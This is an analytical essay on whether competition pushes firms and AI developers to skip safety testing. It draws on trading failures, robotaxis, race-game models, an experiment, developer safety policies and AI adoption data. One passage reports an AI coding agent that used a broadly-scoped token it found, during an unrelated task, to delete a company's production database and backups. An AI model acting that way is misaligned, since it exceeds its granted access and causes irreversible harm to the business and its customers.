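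Knight rewrote part of its order-routing software so that its customers could take part, and began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician forgot to install it on one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted the shares and had not retested the function.

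On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server received some of the new orders and ran the old function. Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC acknowledged that the emails were not designed as alerts.

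Knight bore most of the cost. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and in 2013 it merged with another trading firm. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and prices moved by more than 10%, so some other traders paid too much for their shares and others got a bargain.

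The exchange set the date, though Knight may also have worried that customers would send their orders to another broker if it was not ready. But the deadline is a weak explanation for the failure. Knight did not have a second technician check the installation, which might have taken an hour. If that hour cost $100, it was worth spending to lower the chance of a $460 million loss by more than one in 4.6 million. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check, and the SEC found that its controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, a year before the launch. Knight would probably have skipped the check even without a deadline.

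Hershey also hurried its 1999 software installation to meet a deadline. The company wanted the new system running before 2000, when older programs might misread the date, and switched over in the summer, just before shops stocked up for Halloween. Hershey lost sales, and shops went without goods they had ordered. The same faults would have done less damage in a quieter season, so the timing of the launch mattered as well as the amount of testing.

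### Launches meant to save money or time

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" that sorted incoming calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says the bank claimed the bot was reducing calls, but staff saw them increase. Managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank dropped the cuts. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

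The bank could have waited to see whether calls really fell before announcing the job cuts. Staff spent weeks not knowing whether they would keep their jobs, and if the union is right about the calls, customers probably waited longer too. The bank lost little because it could still reverse the decision. It moved to cut costs too early, but neither the bank nor the union mentions a competitor in its account.

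A much more capable system failed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. Some of the rental companies cannot operate without the software, so they suffered from a mistake by a tool they had not chosen.

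The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a password-like token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company's website did not make the right choice obvious. A customer who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly had no such protection. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent directly.

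Months of testing might not have caught this, because an agent could complete hundreds of coding tasks without coming across such a token. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion and delayed nobody. PocketOS was using the agent for routine work, and there is no sign that a rival's AI had pushed it to do so. Crane partly blames a different kind of competition, in which companies promote the safety of their AI products faster than they deliver it.

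Even the part AI played in a failure can be unclear. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. During one, millions of customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes internal documents that describe a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents it reviewed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, most of the outages are not evidence about the effects of untested AI.

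### Cruise and Waymo

Competition between self-driving car companies is closer to the situation in premise 4. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares four of these companies. Waymo reportedly expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had a worse record. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

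Cruise should have spent more time testing on a small number of streets, but in a race that delay can let a rival win cities and passengers. The pedestrian was hurt, and General Motors later paid for the failure. Cruise both built and operated its system, so it resembled an AI developer more than a payroll company would.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a good part of why some self-driving car companies succeeded and others failed. They argue that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and that safety also contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit, which Uber had to sell. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, had also deployed aggressively and was still in business, though it faced lawsuits and regulators. Waymo may also have been more cautious because it had better technology and funding, in which case its caution did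 not cause its success. Still, Cruise's rush to deploy did not force Waymo to follow.

### When other people bear the cost

The payroll company skipped its test at a 4% gain once other people bore half of the harm from a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same mechanism in older industries. American clothing factories neglected fire safety in the early twentieth century, and steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also competed by spending less on safety. They could do this because passengers, workers and customers bore much of the harm, and most of them could not judge how safe a boat or a factory was. According to the essay, companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them pay for their failures.

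How much a firm suffers for a failure depends partly on whether people can trace the harm back to it. A car crash has an obvious cause and damages the manufacturer's reputation immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more on these algorithms, and it was hard to hold any one company responsible for the effects. Harm from AI systems that refuse a few more valid claims or reject slightly more good job applicants would also be hard to trace, since each person sees only their own case.

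Liability law is meant to make firms pay for the harm they cause. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling makes a firm responsible for its AI, but few people will go to a tribunal over 800 dollars. If one in ten wronged customers does, the firm pays for only about a tenth of the harm.

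Liability is also limited by what a firm owns. A small company that could lose its clients €100 million but owns only €5 million has a reason to treat the loss as €5 million. Even the risk of a large loss of its own doesn't always make a firm careful. Knight paid for most of its failure, yet it had no second person checking the servers.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to test or strengthen it. If a policy covers 80% of the payroll company's loss and the premium is the same whether or not the company tests, testing saves the company only €0.14 million, so it deploys at once. If the insurer charges €0.56 million less to companies that test, the incentive is as strong as it was without insurance. For this to work, the insurer must be able to tell a thorough test from a superficial one, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

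Business customers can sometimes do this checking themselves. If the payroll company's clients ask to see test results before they sign, rivals can't win them over with an untested system, and the company no longer loses clients by testing. This should work best in markets dominated by a few large buyers with technical staff, and worst in markets like that of PocketOS, whose customers are rental companies that can't operate without its software.

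Regulators can also make tests compulsory, as they do for medical devices. Every firm then has to wait, so no rival gains a lead by skipping them. Rules that leave the checks to the firm are weaker. A 2010 SEC rule required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and their chief executives to certify those controls every year. Knight broke the rule, and its $12 million fine was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost.

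### Do safety-critical uses spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forces like these already hold AI back where mistakes matter most. In an earlier paper, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores and insurance pricing, and found that most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because a firm can't easily foresee every situation in which a complex model might fail. Existing regulators enforce much of this caution, though Narayanan and Kapoor mention credible concerns that the rules are already too heavy in some areas.

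Their main example is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Hospitals that know of such cases have good reason to adopt slowly. These cases also show that a test can miss a tool's flaws. If the payroll company's test cut the chance of failure only from 10% to 8%, it would prevent just €0.2 million in expected losses, and the company would skip it even at a 2% gain.

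The testing rule partly supports the argument. If a failure cost €100 million and the payroll company had to pay all of it, the test would be worth €7 million, and the company would wait almost seven months for it even at a 30% gain. Large potential losses can therefore outweigh large gains. But if the company had to pay only a tenth of the loss, the test would be worth €0.7 million again, and at a 30% gain the company would skip it. The slow spread of AI in medicine depends on rules and lawsuits, so AI could spread faster in equally dangerous fields that have neither.

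The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organisations, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Lawyers have already filed documents that cite cases invented by AI. Staff could open a website, sometimes against company policy, so hospitals and law firms did not have to approve the purchase of a complicated system.

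This is also a serious objection to the testing rule, which assumes that somebody at the firm decides when a system goes live. If employees start using it themselves, there may be no test to skip. But the figures do not show how much the doctors relied on the answers. A doctor who co-wrote the reply describes colleagues asking ChatGPT whether a treatment plan has any problems, which leaves the decision to them. A hospital that let software choose treatments would be deploying AI in a much stronger sense.

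The most aggressive firms only partly set the pace of competition. The first payroll company to deploy AI determines when the first people receive wrong payslips, but it pushes rivals to launch only to the extent that it takes their clients. When only one firm in a market of ten has adopted AI, each rival loses few clients. If that firm's system fails, some of its clients will move to the companies that were still testing.

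The two sides have since found some common ground. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint article, Kapoor et al. (November 2025) expected AI to remain unsuitable for uses that need very high reliability until at least 2029. The forecast predates this year's agents, and unsuitable systems can still end up in use. *AI is not normal technology* disagrees with much of the original essay but accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor still rely on the time companies need to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Competition can shorten the first two steps, but having a rival ahead does not get a company past a regulator sooner.

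### How much firms test

Surveys of AI adoption rarely cover how long firms tested a system or why they stopped, so there is little direct evidence on premise 4. Company documents are a rough substitute. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged none (margin of error 54% to 70%). Almost no companies mentioned the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which experts had rated among the most severe.

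The study measures disclosure, not testing, because a company may test carefully without publishing anything about it, or publish principles that nobody follows. (Commonwealth Bank funded it and reviewed the design but, according to the paper, did not influence the results.) Its findings suggest that outsiders could not tell from public documents whether competition had shortened a company's tests. Meanwhile, among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August.

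Checking is best measured in programming. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites data on more than 10,000 developers using AI tools, in which the number of merged changes rose by 98% while their organisations delivered software no faster. Review time rose by 91%, so these teams had not stopped checking. The paper also cites a 2024 Google report in which a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, meaning that new releases caused more trouble. Both findings are correlations from before this year's agents, and neither separates teams by how much competition they faced. If rivals were forcing firms to skip checks, review time should fall most in the most crowded markets, but nobody seems to have measured this.

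## AI developers under competition

At a 4% productivity gain, three months of testing cost the payroll company about half a percent of its annual revenue. The same three months can cost an AI developer far more. Its customers buy the model itself, so every gain improves the product, and outside testers publish scores for a new model within weeks of its release. A business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a better one by changing a few lines of code, while a household usually waits until its insurance policy renews. Developers therefore lose sales to a rival's gain much sooner than insurers do.

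AI developers also use their models to write code and run experiments that help researchers train the next ones. An insurer's claims system, by contrast, doesn't help the insurer build a better claims system.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence, which concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the report, as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic seems to have made as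 much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an index combining Anthropic models' scores on many benchmarks has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. Progress may also be slower on messier work that cannot be graded automatically.

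METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

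Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than 50% of that acceleration to AI. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute to the power of 0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5. Doubling both labour and compute would also double progress, while doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. On this account, a developer with better models also needs money for chips to turn its lead into a faster pace.

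Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the effect on researchers must be very large. Models improve with more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times, but the programmers METR studied in 2025 thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

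Cotra expects the gains to compound because better models speed up the research that produces even better ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

If one of two developers with equally good models doubles its pace for six months, it ends up ahead by what used to be six months of progress. If the other then reaches the same doubled pace, it stays about three months behind at the new speed. If the gains compound, the first developer's lead keeps growing. The second developer cannot catch up by buying its competitor's next model, whereas an insurer that adopts AI late can buy the same claims system as its competitor.

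Competitors see only part of a developer's productivity gains from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with a pace that has hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. Internal use also affects which tests a developer has a reason to cut. Testing a finished model for three months before release costs the company sales, but its own researchers can use the model in the meantime. Testing it before they use it slows the research itself. The pressure to hurry may therefore be strongest for internal use, which customers and competitors cannot see.

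Competition also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other developers.

### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates research. The statement is in the third version of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. In the second, a week later, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

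The policy's threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think it is close to having. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

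Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of that report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

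Managers in other industries have mostly used forecasts as a reason to adopt AI sooner. Anthropic's policy instead uses a forecast to trigger precautions, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Meeting the threshold does not stop development, but Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and for misconduct by staff or models, and test its models more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

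Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. If so, Anthropic is plainly admitting to competitive pressure. But companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about falling behind is weaker evidence there than in an internal plan.

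### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, wrote the standard model of developers who cut safety to win. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses how careful to be, and precautions slow it down. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
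- μ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. When it is high, a team gains little by cutting safety.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

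Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice, each sets

s = μ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if that figure is above 1. With five teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, safety is 0.4. A team that cuts it by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.4 to it, so it gains 0.002. But it would have won one time in five anyway, and in those cases it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which costs the same 0.002. No team wants to move, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

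Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
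| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough relative to risk-taking (a high μ). Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team then wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. AI developers' released models are close to this case because anyone can compare them, and the race model predicts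 the least caution when the lead is narrow. Unreleased models hide part of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see some use in secrecy, but warn that it can make agreements between teams harder.

The race in the model happens once and has a single winner. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and several of them make money at the same time, so coming second is much less damaging than in the model. A disaster also hurts every team equally in the model, while a real developer might lose customers to a more careful rival. Both differences should make real developers more cautious than the table suggests, unless they believe that self-improving AI will leave one winner.

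### An experiment with paired players

People may not calculate the way the teams in the model do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played such a race online for small sums of money. Each player ran a company and raced against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

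Only the winner risked a setback, or both players if they tied. A setback wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules make some risk very attractive. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, the average game length, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins and earns about 110 points. Even in the most dangerous group, the chance of losing it all is 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99.

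The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups is not significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

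The rival's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the calculation. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In a calculation that allows for this, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

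The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe significantly more often in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and both results apply only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers planned all of these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed.

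Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The players also bore all the risk themselves, and Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real failures often hurt others. Real developers could therefore be less careful than the players. Reputation and regulation, which the experiment also leaves out, could make them more careful.

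### What developers have done

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to evaluate new models, where they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts may be true. Outsiders cannot observe whether OpenAI would have tested for longer without rivals, so they cannot tell whether the tests were rushed.

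Written policies give clearer evidence that developers take account of their rivals. The version of the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in the same month lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. A similar clause in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

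Such a clause resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han simulate, in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. In their simulations, this strategy does best when the risk to the player is high, while always choosing Unsafe works better when the risk is low. The clauses are more cautious than pure copying because each sets conditions, but they still let the least careful developer affect the others' standards. Anthropic's earlier clause applied only if a rival behaved dangerously, but under its present policy the company declines to commit alone to the stricter measures, whatever its rivals do.

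### Restraint, and a lawsuit over it

Developers also hold back products they could sell. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic loses some customers this way, though probably not many, since most can do their work with Fable.

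On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies compete, and either could have impressed customers and investors by publishing its method first. Instead, both informed the US government, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. However, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause this research, so the government may have contributed to their restraint. Restraint was also unusually easy to justify, because publication would have helped criminals immediately.

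Company leaders have asked for a broader slowdown. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI supported one of its proposals, to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Chan and Huamani note that Amodei published the essay while METR was still examining Anthropic's data, which showed that progress there had about doubled. Like the firms in Dasdan's model, a company can want everyone to slow down and still speed up on its own. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 in the same way, to mean that Anthropic will admit the evaluators on its own but will slow down only with the rest of the industry.

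An agreement between AI developers to slow down together raises antitrust problems. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

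The suit makes sense from a subscriber's point of view. If every developer delays its next model, customers pay the same price for an older product, while the developers save the cost of racing. But the delay could also protect people who don't subscribe. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to questions about AI. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until companies have that guidance, their lawyers have a reason to advise against agreeing to delay, the one kind of agreement that would remove the competitive pressure.

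### What carries over to adopters

In the testing rule, a developer's loss from delay is far larger than the payroll company's. Each month of delay, a developer risks losing customers who can switch quickly, and if it also delays its own use of the model, it falls behind in research. Both problems are smaller for the insurer and the payroll company. An adopter is most like a developer when AI is most of what it sells. For example, a young company that resells a coding agent has customers who compare products every month.

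The habit of copying a rival's last move may carry over to AI developers more easily, since it appeared among volunteer players who had never run a technology company. Executives in the European experiment also planned to spend more on AI after hearing that similar firms had invested. The two results are only loosely alike, though, because the executives were planning AI spending in general and the players were choosing to take a risk.

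Competition among AI developers can also harm the companies that adopt their models. A bank may test its own customer service system for six months, but the system still relies on a model that its developer may have tested for days. The bank can check how the model handles its customers' questions, but it is unlikely to find a rare fault that the developer missed. The developer may also replace the model several times a year, and the bank's tests may not apply to the new version. The bank can keep the old version while it repeats the tests, but only for as long as the developer continues to offer it.

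## How soon pressure could build, industry by industry

An AI developer can lose customers within weeks of a rival's release. Firms that use AI but don't develop it have longer, depending partly on how many of their competitors use it and how extensively. In this year's surveys, the share of firms using AI ranges from a quarter to nine tenths.

### What the adoption figures count

The US Census Bureau surveys employers of every size and publishes results every two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of employers had used AI in some part of the business, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

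The Bureau has changed its question twice, so the older figures are not comparable. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. By that measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, which raised the share to about 18%. In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new name does not seem to have confused many firms, since the share was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

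Other sources measure AI adoption differently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with data from Ramp, a business payments company, and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Ramp counts only firms that pay for an AI product, so it misses free tools and AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

Britain has two official measures of AI use by businesses. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April, found that 32% used AI, up from 16% in the previous survey. The share of users reporting productivity gains fell, possibly because many had only just started and gains take time to appear. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms about specific technologies,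 and its estimate of AI use among firms with at least ten employees has risen from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35%.

| Source | Share using AI | What counts as use | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 25.0% (October 2026) | Any use in any business function in the past two weeks | American employers of all sizes |
| British government | 32% (early 2026) | The firm says it uses AI | British businesses |
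| ONS | 35% (June 2026) | At least one AI technology | British firms with 10 or more employees |
| Ramp | 55.9% (September 2026) | A payment for an AI product that month | American firms in Ramp's payment data |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion |

Adoption is speeding up. The Census share rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4.8 points in the 24 weeks after that. In 2023 firms expected AI use to spread faster than it did, and by late 2025 their forecasts were about right, according to TechInformed's summary of a government working paper. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% of businesses expected to be using AI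 within six months. Actual use has since exceeded that range.

### Faster than the personal computer

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, measures the adoption of each technology from its first mass-market product. On that basis, American workers have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer, and its overall use, at work and at home, has outpaced both the PC and the internet by a wider margin. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of working-age adults had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC 20% after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). By May 2026, the share who had used generative AI was 62%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

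The comparison slightly favors AI, because anyone who wanted a PC in 1983 had to buy one, while people could try ChatGPT on a machine they already had. It also counts everyone who has used either technology, however little. In late 2024, generative AI assisted with between 1% and 7% of all American working hours, and in 2026 only a quarter of the people who used it did so every day.

### Why shallow use creates little pressure

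Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did with AI's help. Generative AI had spread across many tasks, but no task had an adoption rate above 70% among the workers who do it. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, and only one in six had a rate above 70%.

Firms show the same pattern. British businesses that use AI now use about 1.6 AI technologies on average, up from about 1.4 in late 2023, and only 10% of them told the ONS that they used AI extensively. In America, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Writing marketing emails faster does not make a product much cheaper.

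By a rough calculation, few firms face a serious AI rival. If 35% of firms use AI and 10% of those use it extensively, 3.5% of all firms are deep users. If deep users are spread evenly, a firm with nine competitors has about a 27% chance of facing at least one. By the earlier pricing example, one such competitor would take about 3% of the firm's sales if it had raised its productivity by 30%, and about 0.5% if it had raised it by 4%.

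Small British firms appear about as likely as large ones to use AI extensively. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 28% use AI and 17% of those use it extensively, or 4.8% of all such firms. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 49% use it and 9% of those do so extensively, or 4.4%. Large firms were also more likely to be unsure. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among younger firms too. An established company that watches only its big competitors could therefore miss pressure from smaller or younger ones.

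### Software and call centres

Software has the shortest lags. Information companies, which include software firms, have led Ramp's AI adoption figures since 2023, and this year's code rewrites show how soon gains can follow adoption. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), the engineer who led the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

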